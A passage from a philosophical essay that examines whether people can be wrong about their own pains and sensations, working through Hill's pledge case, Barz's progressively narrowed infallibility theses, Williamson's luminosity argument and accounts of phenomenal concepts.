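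An earlier pooled analysis of 603 people, *Meta-analysis of neural systems underlying placebo analgesia from individual participant fMRI data*, found small reductions in pain-related brain activity. It did not establish whether these came from changes in how the nervous system processed the stimulus or from emotion and decision-making. *Expectation generation and its effect on subsequent pain and visual perception* cites evidence that expectations can affect processing as early as the spinal cord, and other evidence that they mainly affect later stages.

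The results for placebos may not apply to the pledge, because he expects pain rather than relief. Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) found in *Nocebo effects are stronger and more persistent than placebo effects* that expecting more pain has larger and longer-lasting effects in healthy people than expecting less.

But even if expectation works entirely at a late stage, it doesn't follow that the pledge misjudged his sensation. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as partly an emotional experience, so a change in how the brain evaluates a stimulus may be a change in the pain itself. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues distinguish effects on how the brain constructs the experience of pain from passing biases in people's decisions. The pledge's belief could be true if the threat affected his experience and false if it only biased his decision, and either effect could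 leave the neurologic pain signature unchanged.

A brain measure also gives only limited grounds for rejecting a person's report. Researchers chose the signature because it predicted how much pain people said they felt, so it would be a poor guide to pain if those reports had been mostly wrong. Using it to question a particular report isn't circular, because the reports only need to be mostly right, as most critics of infallibility believe they are. But when the signature and a report disagree, either could be mistaken.

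### Was the pledge in pain?

The experiments make a real pain plausible, especially in Hill's original version. If the tip of the icicle hurt even slightly, the threat probably made it hurt more. The case for a real pain is much weaker if the members used a blunt ice cube and removed it at once. None of these experiments showed that expectation can turn a painless chill into pain within a split second, and the volunteers with the pens rarely reported a pulse that wasn't there.

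A false belief is plausible in that version too, but the experiments give little direct evidence of one beyond the confident false alarms, and even those are ambiguous. A volunteer who was "definitely" sure of a pulse may have misjudged an ordinary feeling in her hand, or she may have felt a prick that her expectation produced. The pledge's second thoughts are still the best evidence that he felt only cold.

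Even much stronger results wouldn't establish the infallibility thesis. The experimenters changed what people *expected* to feel, but the thesis is about what people *believe* they are feeling. A volunteer who expects a prick, feels nothing and says so is not a counterexample to the thesis, because she doesn't believe she felt one. And however often expecting pain causes pain, it doesn't follow that it must always do so.

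The way expectation affects pain gives another reason for doubt. If fear makes a touch hurt through signals from one part of the brain to another, an injury or a drug could presumably block those signals. A pledge whose signals were blocked might be just as frightened, and just as ready to judge that he was in pain, but feel only the cold. To rule out this case, the defender would have to argue, as Lewis's proposal suggests, that the pledge's state wouldn't count as a belief that he was in pain, and no pain rating or brain scan could show that.

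## Restricting the thesis to simple sensations

Defenders of infallibility have usually answered counterexamples by excluding the problematic judgments from the thesis and keeping the rest. Barz traces this process through six numbered versions of the thesis, each narrower than the one before. Most of the counterexamples have nothing to do with fear or expectation, so a defender could accept those and still insist that nobody could make the pledge's mistake.

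### From all mental states to feelings

The widest version covers every kind of mental state, however the person thinks of it:

- **Infallibility0:** Necessarily, if a person judges "I am in M now", and M refers to a type of mental state, then she is in M.

Suppose that Ruth's slight headaches are a certain brain state, N. A scanner that she doesn't know is broken indicates that she is in N, so she judges "I am in N now". She has no headache, so her judgment is false. A defender could reply that headaches aren't brain states, but then infallibility would depend on rejecting materialism, which is just as controversial. Barz thinks the defender does better to limit the thesis to everyday concepts, such as those of pain, belief and hearing:

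- **Infallibility1:** Necessarily, if a person judges "I am in M now", and M is an everyday concept of a type of mental state, then she is in M.

This excludes the judgment about N, but it still covers judgments based on testimony, such as that of the person whose friend wrongly persuades her that she is angry. The next version therefore requires introspection:

- **Infallibility2:** Necessarily, if a person judges *by introspection* "I am in M now", and M is an everyday concept of a type of mental state, then she is in M.

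Barz's counterexample is Ralph, a philosophy professor whom Schwitzgebel invented. Ralph sincerely argues that men and women are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of term the women in his class rarely look bright to him, and he is more surprised by a good comment from a woman than from a man. Barz concludes that Ralph doesn't believe men and women are equally intelligent, although Ralph may judge by introspection that he does, partly because he doesn't want to think of himself as sexist.

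This isn't decisive. Someone could say that Ralph does believe in equality and fails to live up to it, and Schwitzgebel himself thinks that Ralph is somewhere between believing and not believing. But a defender loses little by conceding the point, since believing something, like being in love, depends partly on how a person would react in other situations. The next version therefore covers only conscious episodes:

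- **Infallibility3:** Necessarily, if a person judges by introspection "I am in M now", and M is an everyday concept of a type of conscious episode, then she is in M.

But some everyday concepts of conscious episodes also imply something about the world outside the mind. A woman who judges that she hears rain on the window is wrong if the sound comes from a tap. Barz thinks the concept of pain is similar, because it partly concerns causes and effects. Damage to the body typically causes pain, and pain typically makes people want to get rid of it. He imagines neuroscientists stimulating a part of his brain that bodily damage never activates and that never produces a desire to be rid of anything. The result feels exactly like pain but has the wrong causes and effects. The scientists call it "prain", and Barz would be wrong if he judged that he was in pain.

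It is doubtful that prain wouldn't be pain. Most people would call a state that felt exactly like agony a pain, whatever caused it, and it is hard to imagine such a state that nobody wanted to stop. But the defender can avoid this dispute by making the thesis about the feeling that pain and prain share:

- **Infallibility4:** Necessarily, if a person judges by introspection "I am experiencing Q now", and Q is a phenomenal concept, then she is experiencing Q.

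A *phenomenal concept* picks out an experience by what it is like. Ordinary language has few words reserved for such concepts, so people express them with words that have other uses. "Red" usually describes things such as the Chinese flag, but it can also describe what it is like to see the flag. Likewise, "pain" can be used to refer only to how pain feels.

### A speckled hen and a circle of lights

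Infallibility4 still covers qualities that are too complicated to recognize reliably. In an example that goes back to Roderick Chisholm in 1942, someone clearly sees a hen with 48 speckles on the side facing her. Her experience has the quality of 48-speckledness, or Q48. She can't tell Q48 from Q47 by introspection, so she may wrongly judge that she is experiencing Q47.

A defender might answer that one speckle makes no difference to how the hen looks. Q47 would then be the same quality as Q48, and her judgment would be true. Barz replies that this answer leads to an absurd conclusion:

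1. If one speckle never makes a difference to how a hen looks, then Q47 = Q48.
2. For the same reason, Q48 = Q49, Q49 = Q50, and so on up to Q999 = Q1000.
3. Identity is transitive: if a = b and b = c, then a = c.
4. So Q47 = Q1000.
5. But a hen with 47 speckles looks very different from a hen with 1,000.

At least one of the 953 steps from 47 to 1,000 must therefore change how the hen looks. The argument doesn't show that the step from 47 to 48 does. But if the viewer can't detect any single step, she could confuse at least one pair of different qualities.

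The defender could instead say that the experience has no definite number of speckles. This blocks the transitivity argument, because the qualities Q47 and Q48 would then not exist. But the judgment that the hen looks to have exactly 47 speckles would still be false, because the hen would simply look to have a lot of them.

Zimmerman (2002), in *Infallible Introspection*, discusses a similar mistake that Gareth Evans described in 1982. A man sees ten points of light in a circle, forgets where he started counting, and says that he seems to see eleven. He is wrong about the lights and about how they look to him. Zimmerman adds that if the man wanted to snap his fingers once for each light he seemed to see, he would snap them eleven times, so the mistake isn't a slip of the tongue.

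Evans thought that a mistake was much harder to make sense of when the concept was as elementary as "red". Barz's next version makes use of this difference:

- **Infallibility5:** Necessarily, if a person judges by introspection "I am experiencing Q now", and Q is a phenomenal concept of a simple quality, then she is experiencing Q.

Barz's examples of simple qualities are the redness, hardness, warmth and bitterness of experiences, and pain considered only as a feeling. He finds the thesis restricted to these qualities fairly plausible, but thinks Armstrong's distinct-existences argument defeats it. His two remaining versions of the thesis therefore concern judgments that contain the experience they are about.

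The speckled hen problem also arises for simple qualities. A precise shade of red has no parts to count, so it seems as simple as redness. But a series of shades can run from red to orange in steps too small to notice, and the transitivity argument shows that some of those steps must change how the colour looks. A person could then confuse one shade with the next. To protect Infallibility5, a defender would have to deny that people have phenomenal concepts of such precise shades. This denial is plausible for shades they remember, but less so for a shade they are looking at and could call "this one".

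### Judgments that make themselves true

Defenders also need to explain why people would be infallible about red but not about eleven. One explanation starts from a kind of judgment that makes itself true. In 1988, Tyler Burge pointed out that a person can't judge "I am thinking that whales are mammals" without thinking that whales are mammals. The thought she describes is part of her judgment, so the judgment can't be false.

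Shoemaker, in *Introspection and Phenomenal Character*, proposes something similar for experiences. He thinks experiences represent things as being a certain way, and a belief about an experience may include part of what the experience represents. On his proposal, the experience and the belief share a single occurrence of that content, so the person can't have the belief without that part of the experience. Zimmerman's example is a woman who judges that she feels cold. If her feeling of cold is literally part of her judgment, she can't make the judgment without feeling cold.

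The proposal would also explain self-intimation, since reflecting on an experience would make it part of a larger state that works as a belief. But Shoemaker isn't sure the proposal is right. One difficulty is that a person can go on believing that she felt cold after the feeling has gone. Her memory can't contain a feeling that no longer exists, and it is unclear how a belief that included the feeling at first could continue without it.

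Zimmerman raises another difficulty. A judgment is a thought that someone accepts, so it isn't surprising that a judgment about a thought can include that thought. This explanation doesn't extend to sensations, because a judgment isn't a sensation that someone accepts. Even if judging always involves some kind of consciousness, it needn't be the kind involved in having the sensation. A woman can judge that she is *thinking* about being cold without feeling cold, and it's unclear why she would have to feel cold to judge that she feels cold.

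Zimmerman considers two answers. The weaker is that she might be wrong about whether she is feeling cold or only thinking about it, but not about whether she is conscious of cold. Zimmerman recognizes that this gives up infallibility about sensations. It also allows that the pledge could be wrong about feeling pain, because he has probably thought of little else since he saw the razor and might briefly mistake the thought for the feeling.

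Zimmerman's other answer is that anyone who confused thinking about cold with feeling cold would be so deranged that we would doubt whether she had the concepts needed for the judgment. This is reasonable if the confusion lasts, but much less convincing if it lasts a split second and she corrects it herself.

If Zimmerman can answer this difficulty, he can explain the difference between red and eleven. When someone looks at a tomato, her experience represents it as red. Her judgment that it looks red takes over that content and adds only that she is having a visual experience of it. The man in Evans's example sees ten lights, but his experience doesn't represent them *as* ten, just as ancient astronomers could see Venus in the evening without representing it as the morning star. He has to count the lights to get a number, so any mistake in counting carries over into his judgment.

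This explanation distinguishes what an experience represents from what the person works out from it. That is different from distinguishing colours from numbers, because an experience may represent small numbers directly. Most people, for example, can see at a glance that there are three lights in front of them.

People can also make mistakes about red without counting anything. In an example that Byrne and Paul base on a different paper by Burge, from 1979, Scarlett applies the word "red" a little too widely. She looks at a reddish-orange carrot in good light and says "That looks red to me". She is sincere, but the carrot looks reddish orange to her, so her belief is false.

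Zimmerman limits his claim to people who are competent with the concepts they use, and a defender could say that Scarlett isn't. But Burge argued that people can hold beliefs involving concepts they only partly understand. If competence requires knowing exactly where red ends and orange begins, few people are competent, and the thesis covers few judgments. If it requires only a normal ability to use the word, Scarlett may well be competent. The pledge's mistake differs from hers because he has no lasting confusion about what counts as pain.

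### A morning of slow warming

Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) gives an argument about feeling cold that seems to threaten the thesis even for simple concepts. Williamson calls a condition *luminous* if anyone who is in it is in a position to know that she is. The following version of the argument is close to Srinivasan's in *Are We Luminous?* (2013).

Ruth feels freezing at dawn and hot by noon, but she warms up too slowly to notice any difference from one millisecond to the next. All morning she attends carefully to whether she feels cold, so whenever she can know that she feels cold, she knows it.

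1. At dawn, Ruth feels cold.
2. At noon, Ruth doesn't feel cold.
3. Suppose that feeling cold is luminous. Then whenever Ruth feels cold, she knows that she feels cold.
4. If Ruth knows at one moment that she feels cold, then she still feels cold a millisecond later.
5. By steps 1 and 3, Ruth knows at dawn that she feels cold. So by step 4, she feels cold a millisecond after dawn.
6. Repeating this reasoning for every millisecond of the morning shows that she feels cold at noon.
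7. This contradicts step 2, so either step 3 or step 4 is false.

If noon comes six hours after dawn, the reasoning must be repeated 21.6 million times. Williamson keeps step 4 and concludes that feeling cold isn't luminous. He thinks similar arguments work for almost every other condition, including being in pain.

The argument is against the knowledge version of self-intimation, which Alston called omniscience, not against infallibility. But Williamson assumes that infallibility is false when he supports step 4.

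That support comes from the idea that knowledge has to be safe from error. Srinivasan illustrates this with someone who looks out of a window and correctly believes that it is raining. A prankster has put a screen outside the window that shows a picture of rain. If the rain had just stopped, she would still have believed it was raining, so she doesn't know that it is.

Suppose Ruth feels cold and believes that she does, but a millisecond later she no longer feels cold. She can't distinguish the two moments, so she could easily have gone on believing that she felt cold, and that later belief would have been false. So her earlier belief, though true, wasn't safe enough to be knowledge. This is why, according to Williamson, she can know that she feels cold only if she will still feel cold a millisecond later.

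A defender of infallibility denies the assumption that Ruth could have gone on believing she felt cold after the feeling stopped. If nobody can believe that she feels cold unless she does, there is no possible morning on which Ruth's belief outlasts the feeling. Zimmerman makes this objection, and so does Schwarz, in *Luminosity and Infallibility*. Srinivasan replies to the related suggestion that Ruth's belief might happen to stop at exactly the right moment. She argues that it could still have lasted slightly longer on a very similar morning, because human beliefs don't follow feelings that precisely. This claim about human beliefs is plausible, but a defender who thinks that the belief requires the feeling won't accept that such a morning is possible, so the argument can't show that defender that people are fallible about feeling cold.

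Another version of the argument relies on Ruth's confidence rather than on a false belief. Barz illustrates it with numbers in *Luminosity Guaranteed*. Suppose that a person believes something when her confidence in it is at least 0.8. At the last moment when Ruth feels cold, her confidence that she does is exactly 0.8. A millisecond later, she no longer feels cold and her confidence is 0.7999. She no longer believes that she feels cold, but she is almost as confident of it as before. If such high confidence in a falsehood makes the earlier belief unsafe, then Ruth felt cold without knowing it. But she never had a false belief about it, so even if this version works, it counts against luminosity and not against infallibility.

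Zimmerman also considers what would follow if Williamson were right that people can make mistakes near the boundary. "Cold" seems as simple as "red", so someone could then judge that she feels cold when she feels cool, or that an experience of dark orange is an experience of red. Zimmerman answers that an unnoticed process of classifying must have come between the experience and the judgment, much as counting came between the lights and the judgment about eleven. Ruth may still be infallible when she judges only that she feels like *this*, and her mistake is to suppose that feeling like this is feeling cold.

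According to Zimmerman, this fits cases where someone isn't sure whether she feels cold. In a sense, she knows exactly how she feels and is unsure only how to describe it. He also considers the possibility that she can't put what she knows into words at all, not even with the word "this". Shoemaker leans towards that view, and he notes that his proposal is compatible with the fallibility of every belief that consists entirely of concepts.

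The reply saves a kind of infallibility but gives up Infallibility5 for the ordinary judgment "I feel cold". It also weakens the explanation of why people can't be wrong about red. Zimmerman infers that the hidden classifying process exists because, on his theory, Ruth couldn't have made a mistake without it; he doesn't find it by studying her. By the same reasoning, any mistake about red would show only that a hidden process had intervened. Unless there is some other way to detect such processes, we can't use the theory to tell in advance which ordinary judgments about simple qualities are safe from error.

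### Why the pledge's mistake is different

The pledge's judgment seems to meet every condition in Infallibility5. He uses the concept of pain for how the touch feels, and at least some possible pledges judge by introspection rather than inference. Pain is one of Barz's standard examples of a simple quality. Hill relied on the case for this reason. So if one possible pledge feels only cold while judging that he feels pain, Infallibility5 is false.

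Any mistake Ruth makes has a different source from the pledge's, though the two cases look similar. She is calm and attends to her feelings all morning, but she may still misjudge them near the boundary, because the feelings on either side of it are almost exactly alike. Further attention might not help her. The pledge is frightened and hurried, and on Hill's account he takes one kind of sensation for another. He can correct himself with a moment's attention.

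A defender has a reply to Ruth's mistake that doesn't work for the pledge's. Near the boundary, it may be neither true nor false that Ruth feels cold. If so, her belief that she feels cold is neither true nor false. This still refutes Infallibility5 as it stands, because the belief isn't true, but the defender can retreat to the claim that nobody judges that she has a simple sensation when she *clearly* doesn't.

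An example from Vogel, which Srinivasan discusses, illustrates this. A baseball umpire is always right about which pitches miss the strike zone, except that he occasionally says a pitch missed when it was too close to call. Nobody could catch him in a clear mistake. People might be like this about their sensations. If so, the pledge would have to be in a borderline state between being in pain and not being in pain, but his story doesn't suggest that. When he attends to the sensation, he has no trouble classifying it as cold.

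The defender could say that sudden cold is so similar to pain that the sensation in the first instant was a borderline case of pain. That may be true of a sharp icicle. But two sensations can be similar without either being a borderline case of the other. A lime looks like a small green lemon, and a shopper in a hurry may confuse them, but that doesn't make the lime a borderline case of a lemon.

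Defenders could also limit the thesis to people who are calm and attentive, which excludes the pledge but not Ruth. The table shows which of the two mistakes, if possible, would refute each version of Infallibility5.

| Judgments covered | Ruth's mistake near the boundary | The pledge's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| All introspective judgments about simple sensations | Refutes it | Refutes it |
| Only those about clear cases | Doesn't refute it | Refutes it |
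| Only those made calmly and attentively | Refutes it | Doesn't refute it |
| Only those made calmly and attentively about clear cases | Doesn't refute it | Doesn't refute it |

The last version plausibly describes most adults, but it is much weaker than the defenders' original claim. It also isn't obviously a *necessary* truth, as Churchland's example of the man who regains feeling after fifty years suggests.

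The two mistakes also have different consequences for knowledge. If Williamson is right about safety, people near the boundary between feeling cold and not feeling cold may not know which side they are on, however careful they are. The pledge's mistake has no such effect on ordinary judgments. It gives someone who calmly notices that her tooth hurts no reason to doubt that she is in pain, because her situation is nothing like his. His mistake also isn't the false belief that Williamson needs, which must be one Ruth could easily have formed while attending carefully.

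## Judgments that contain the sensation they are about, from 2001

Suppose the pledge judges only "I am feeling *this*", without classifying the feeling. If the feeling is part of that judgment, he can't make the judgment without having the feeling. This idea revived infallibilism after 2001, when Brie Gertler claimed "Cartesian certainty" for some introspective judgments. Barz finds versions of the idea in work by Gertler, by David Chalmers, by Terry Horgan and Uriah Kriegel, and by Katalin Balog.

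Barz reads all of these philosophers as answering the distinct-existences argument. Jackson had answered Armstrong by questioning Hume's principle, but they reject Armstrong's other premise, that a judgment shares no part with the sensation it is about. They think that judgments of a special class contain the sensation they are about and could not exist without it, just as a wooden cross could not exist without its horizontal bar.

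### Four accounts of how a judgment contains a sensation

Gertler, in *Renewed Acquaintance*, asks her readers to pinch themselves gently and attend to the sensation. She thinks they can then know something about it in an unusually direct way. Her model is Bertrand Russell's notion of *acquaintance*, a direct awareness of something that doesn't depend on inference. According to her "acquaintance approach", some introspective knowledge consists of judgments that:

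1. are tied directly, and not merely by causation, to the facts that make them true;
2. depend for their justification only on the person's conscious states at the time; and
3. are more strongly justified than any empirical judgment that fails to meet the first two conditions.

The pain makes the judgment "I'm experiencing pain" true. Gertler thinks the most promising way to connect the judgment directly to the pain is to have the pain supply part of the judgment's content. In her 2001 paper, she described the experience as embedded in the judgment.

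Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, distinguishes several concepts a person can have of one quality. Someone looking at a tomato can think of the quality of her experience as the one that red things typically cause, in her or in most people. She can also think of it as "this quality, whatever it happens to be", or in terms of what it is like, using what Chalmers calls a *pure* phenomenal concept. His example is Mary, Frank Jackson's fictional scientist, who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has seen only black and white. When she first sees something red, she acquires a pure concept of what that is like, which Chalmers writes as R.

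A *direct* phenomenal concept gets its content from an experience the person is having at the time. Chalmers describes the experience as "somehow present inside the concept's sense", and holds that what he calls direct phenomenal beliefs cannot be false.

Horgan and Kriegel defended a thesis they called limited phenomenal infallibility in 2007. As Stratman (2022), in *The Limited Phenomenal Infallibility thesis*, explains it, the thesis protects only beliefs that meet four conditions:

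- **Singular:** the belief attributes a quality to one particular experience.
- **Present:** the person is having the experience now.
- **Phenomenal:** she thinks of the experience and its quality by how they feel, not by a description such as "what red things typically cause".
- **Bracketed:** she sets aside everything that relates the experience to other things, including its usual causes and how she has classified similar experiences.

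Let e be the way she thinks of the experience, p the way she thinks of its quality, and B[e, p] the belief that the experience has the quality. The thesis is that, necessarily, if B[e, p] meets the four conditions, it is true at the time she has it. Bracketing alone doesn't answer Armstrong, because a belief could involve no comparisons and still be separate from the feeling it is about. The answer comes from Horgan and Kriegel's further claim that experiences "go into" some of the beliefs about them.

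Balog's account, from 2012, is the most literal. The expression "'tree'", with its quotation marks, contains the word it refers to. Balog suggests that the mind can similarly build a concept around a current experience. She writes mental quotation marks as asterisks, so if ◊ is an experience, *◊* is a concept that contains it. Barz prefers this to Chalmers's description because the sense of a concept is abstract, so nothing can literally be inside it.

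Quotation marks in the mind may seem odd, but Barz replies that any mental operation that makes an experience part of a concept would do. Some such operation is needed, because if Ruth merely attends to her headache and thinks "this", her thought may be as separate from the headache as a pointing finger is from a tree. David Papineau, whose account Balog drew on, later moved away from that account. So these accounts show how Armstrong's premise could be false, but they don't show that people actually make judgments of this kind.

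Even if some judgments contain the sensations they are about, that doesn't guarantee that they are true. Suppose Ruth builds a concept, *◊*, around her headache and judges "I am *not* having *◊* now". Her judgment contains the headache but is false. To be infallible, a judgment must contain the sensation and claim no more about it than its presence guarantees.

### What the pledge can still get wrong

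The pledge formed his concept of pain from earlier cuts, burns and toothaches. He can use it without being in pain, and presumably did when he saw the razor. When he judges "I am in pain", he applies this standing concept to a new sensation. The judgment needn't contain a pain, so the four accounts give no reason to think it is infallible.

Gertler would probably be untroubled by the pledge's mistake. She claims only that *some* introspective knowledge has the three features she lists, and denies that her approach makes people infallible about their experiences in general. She compares her view to the claim that pure reason gives us especially secure knowledge of mathematics. Someone who accepts that claim can admit that people calculate carelessly or let their expectations bias the result. The pledge's expectations could bias his judgment in the same way.

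Horgan and Kriegel discuss an ice-cube version of the case, taken from Shoemaker. Stratman reports that they consider it about as close to a counterexample as anyone could get. They reply that even if the victim wrongly classifies his experience as painful, he isn't wrong in judging "that it feels like *this*". They treat the speckled hen the same way. Someone who miscounts its speckles can still truly believe that her experience has "this feature", however many speckles that involves.

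This reply is better than the darts player's excuse, because we can tell from a judgment's content whether it is bracketed, without first finding out whether it is true. But the reply defends a different judgment from the one Hill said was mistaken. If the pledge felt only cold, the three judgments he might make can be assessed as follows.

| The pledge's judgment | Does it contain his sensation? | Is it true? |
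|---|---|---|
| "I am in pain" | No | No |
| "I am feeling *this*" | Yes | Yes |
| "*This* is pain" | Yes | No |

The pledge's judgment "*This* is pain" contains the sensation of cold it is about, but in making it he also compares that sensation with pains he has had before. The comparison is wrong, and having the sensation inside the judgment doesn't correct it.

The pledge could judge "*This* is pain" infallibly if he let "pain" mean whatever kind of feeling he was having. If he felt only cold, "pain" would mean cold, and his judgment would be true. Someone who used "blue" for whatever colour she was looking at would likewise never be wrong about "blue", but this would not show whether she could recognize blue.

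If the icicle really hurts, his judgment could contain a pain, and "*This* is pain" would be true. But the judgment would still depend on his matching the pain with earlier ones, and nothing about the pain guarantees that he will match it correctly.

### A tomato taken for a perfect circle

A defender might hope to avoid the comparison with earlier pains by using the present sensation to represent a whole *kind* of sensation. Balog allows a mental quotation to refer either to the particular experience it contains or to a kind that the experience belongs to. Barz's next version of the thesis covers both:

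- **Infallibility6:** Necessarily, if a person judges by introspection "I am having *◊* now", her judgment is true.

Barz considers two meanings of "having" in the judgment "I am having *◊* now." If it requires being under the impression of facing a red object, he thinks the judgment may be false even when someone is looking at a tomato. He compares the experience with a portrait. A viewer can see a face, or see paint on a flat surface, but he thinks she can't do both at once, although switching quickly may make it seem as if she can. Similarly, he thinks someone who attends to the redness of her experience loses the impression of a red object. This is doubtful, since a tomato doesn't seem to stop looking red when someone thinks about how it looks. But Barz doesn't rely on this claim, and he interprets "having" to require only that the quality is present to her mind.

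His main objection concerns the many kinds to which a single experience belongs. An experience of a ripe tomato resembles an experience of a red patch in colour, and experiences of other tomato-shaped things in shape. To form a concept of one kind, a person must attend to one quality and ignore the rest. Keith Lehrer, who calls this process "exemplarization", pointed out that it can go wrong, so that the person represents a kind to which her own example doesn't belong.

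Suppose she attends to the shape in her experience of the tomato. Without noticing, she smooths out its irregularities and forms a concept of perfect circularity. She then judges "I am having *◊* now". Here *◊* contains her experience of a slightly lumpy shape but refers to experiences of perfect circles, so her judgment is false. Barz admits that such a mistake is extremely unlikely, given how human minds work, but he wouldn't guarantee that it is impossible. A possible case is enough to refute Infallibility6.

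The pledge could make a similar mistake. The touch of the ice feels sudden, sharp and unpleasant as well as cold. If he uses this sensation to represent a kind, fear might lead him to turn "sharp and unpleasant" into "painful", as the other person turned a lumpy shape into a circle. His judgment would then contain a sensation of cold but mean that he was in pain. This is probably the closest "*This* is pain" can come to the protected class, and the judgment may still be false.

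A defender could reply that a concept is direct only if it refers to a kind that includes the sensation it contains. On this view, the pledge has tried and failed to make a direct concept, just as nobody can name the word "bush" by putting "tree" in quotation marks. This rules out Barz's counterexample, but the pledge may be unable to tell whether his own judgment is direct, even if he knows that direct judgments are always true.

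On Balog's account, a concept's reference depends on when the person would judge "same kind of experience." The concept refers to reddish experiences, for example, if she would make that judgment whenever she had one. Barz replies that this doesn't explain how she comes to use the concept that way, and thinks the most likely explanation is the process of abstraction, which can go wrong. Balog's account also makes it hard to say what the pledge means. If, in his fright, he would judge "same kind" of both real pains and sudden chills, perhaps his concept covers both. His judgment would then be true but wouldn't mean that he was in pain.

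### True because it exists

To avoid mistakes about kinds, Barz restricts the thesis once more:

- **Infallibility7:** Necessarily, if a person judges by introspection "I am having *◊* now", where *◊* refers to the very experience it contains, her judgment is true.

Barz can't find a counterexample, and it is hard to see how there could be one. The judgment is only that the person making it is having a certain experience, and that experience is part of the judgment.

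Barz disagrees with the other defenders about why such judgments are infallible. They appeal to acquaintance, or to what Horgan and Kriegel call inner awareness, a special relation that people have only to their own current experiences. Barz compares the judgment with saying aloud "I am uttering 'shoo-be-doo-be-doo' now", where the quoted phrase refers to the very sounds the speaker is making. Nobody can say this falsely, because a person who didn't make the sounds wouldn't have said the sentence. This explanation doesn't depend on speakers having a special insight into their own sounds.

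Barz calls such sentences and judgments *self-verifying*. If E(x) means that x exists and T(x) means that x is true, then:

x is self-verifying if and only if □(E(x) → T(x))

Necessarily, if the speaker makes this statement, it is true. But the statement is not itself a necessary truth, because she could have kept quiet, and then it would have been false that she was uttering "shoo-be-doo-be-doo".

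Barz argues that acquaintance is neither sufficient nor necessary for this kind of infallibility. "I am not having *◊* now" requires just as much acquaintance as "I am having *◊* now", but it is false. Burge's example, "I am thinking that whales are mammals", is self-verifying, but Barz thinks a creature with no conscious experiences could judge it truly. He acknowledges that some philosophers would disagree because they think conscious thoughts have phenomenal qualities of their own that the thinker must be acquainted with.

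These examples show that acquaintance isn't the whole explanation, but it may be part of it. Turning a key won't start a car with an empty tank, and some cars start without a key, but turning the key can still help explain why a particular car started. Barz accepts that a person needs acquaintance to form the concept *◊*. He is right, though, that once the judgment exists, its truth doesn't depend on how well she understands her experience.

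Barz also considers the objection that if Ruth had to choose between "I am having *◊* now" and "I am not having *◊* now", she would know which was true, and acquaintance seems to explain how. He replies that how she knows is a different question from why the judgment can't be false. He adds that Ruth could work out which is true by reasoning that self-verifying judgments are always true. But a child with a stubbed toe knows that she feels *this* without any such reasoning, so acquaintance may still be needed to explain her knowledge.

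Gertler agrees that a judgment tied directly to the fact that makes it true must be true, but she says this has no immediate implications for knowledge. Suppose an evil genius causes you to judge that an evil genius is controlling your thoughts. Your judgment is true, and the fact that makes it true caused it, but you don't know that it is true. This is why she adds the conditions about justification.

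### A belief about pain that is true by luck

A recent exchange about pain also concerns the difference between truth and knowledge. In 1963, Edmund Gettier argued that a justified true belief may fall short of knowledge. A standard example is someone who reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right. In *The Case of Patient Smith*, Elliott Crozat uses such a case to argue that a person's belief that he feels pain can be fallibly justified and true only by luck.

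Mark Anthony Dacela and Kurt Christian Tubera deny that Crozat's example is a real Gettier case. The University of the Philippines' *Paper looks into Crozat’s Gettier-type case* (2026) summarizes their argument as a dilemma:

- If the pain and the belief are causally connected, the belief is justified and not lucky, so it is knowledge.
- If they aren't causally connected, the belief is either unjustified or justified but false.

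Gertler's evil genius case undermines the claim about causally connected beliefs by showing that a fact can cause a true belief without the believer knowing that fact. A defender of direct phenomenal concepts would also object that a pain can be part of a belief, which is a closer connection than causing the belief.

The dilemma is also an awkward defence of infallibility. If someone could have a justified but false belief that he felt pain, the infallibility thesis would be false, whether or not Patient Smith was a Gettier case. Dacela and Tubera may have classified Crozat's example correctly without showing that beliefs about pain can't be mistaken.

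A successful Gettier case wouldn't refute the infallibility thesis if the thesis says only that beliefs about being in pain are always true. A pledge might be hurt by an icicle but be so frightened that he would have believed he was in pain even if it hadn't hurt. His belief would be true partly by luck, so perhaps he wouldn't know that he was in pain. If he didn't, the case would be a counterexample to infallibility as Alston defined it, on which believing that one is in pain guarantees knowing it.

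### Whether there are beliefs that happen in a moment

Stratman attacks Horgan and Kriegel's thesis without offering a counterexample, because he expects that they would escape any counterexample by bracketing more. His paper, which appeared online in 2022 and in print in 2025, argues instead that the beliefs they describe don't exist:

1. If limited phenomenal infallibility is true, there are occurrent beliefs.
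2. There are no occurrent beliefs.
3. So the thesis is either false or true only because it applies to nothing.

An *occurrent* belief happens in a person's mind at a particular time, unlike a standing belief, such as the belief that grass is green, which she keeps while asleep. Horgan and Kriegel say the beliefs they mean are occurrent, because these beliefs accompany a passing experience.

In support of step 2, Stratman argues that a genuine belief must be *able* to endure beyond the moment someone acquires it. Beliefs help explain what people do. If Jones believes that there is beer in the fridge and wants some, he will probably go to the fridge. Such explanations would be far more complicated if beliefs couldn't last, because Jones would have to acquire the belief again each time he needed it. Stratman also argues that knowing something and believing it are the same mental state, and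 that knowledge must be able to endure.

Stratman then distinguishes states from events. Being five feet tall is a state, which is wholly present at every moment while it lasts. An event unfolds over time and has earlier and later parts. He thinks so-called occurrent beliefs are events. Events can't endure as states do, so he concludes that occurrent beliefs aren't really beliefs.

David Pitt had objected to this sort of view on the grounds that someone might believe something briefly and then change his mind or forget it. Stratman answers that he requires only that the belief *could* have endured. By this standard, the pledge may really have believed that he was in pain, since he might have gone on believing that the touch had hurt if nobody had asked him to think again. Stratman's argument would then not refute Hill's counterexample, but it would rule out the beliefs that Horgan and Kriegel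 wanted to protect.

The obvious reply is to talk about judgments instead of beliefs. Judging is plausibly an event, and a judgment can be true or false even if it lasts only a second. Gertler's approach and Barz's versions of the thesis already concern judgments. Stratman suggests that the bracketing condition prevents Horgan and Kriegel from restating their thesis in terms of events. Even if he is right, his argument doesn't affect Infallibility7, which mentions neither belief nor bracketing.

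### Is this kind of infallibility banal?

Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, dismisses infallible judgments about current mental states as "banal cases of self-fulfillment". Barz's explanation of Infallibility7 makes this charge plausible. Anyone who says "I am uttering something now" speaks truly, but this doesn't show that she is observant. Similarly, a person could be completely unable to tell pains from itches and tickles and still be infallible about having *this*.

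Chalmers answered this charge in 2003, before Schwitzgebel made it. He imagines Jill showing Jack her favourite shape, which turns out to be a circle. When Jack thinks "This shape is a circle", he learns something, because "this shape" could equally have referred to a square. Chalmers thinks Mary likewise learns something when she sees red for the first time and thinks "This quality is R". She couldn't have worked out in advance that the quality she was attending to would be R.

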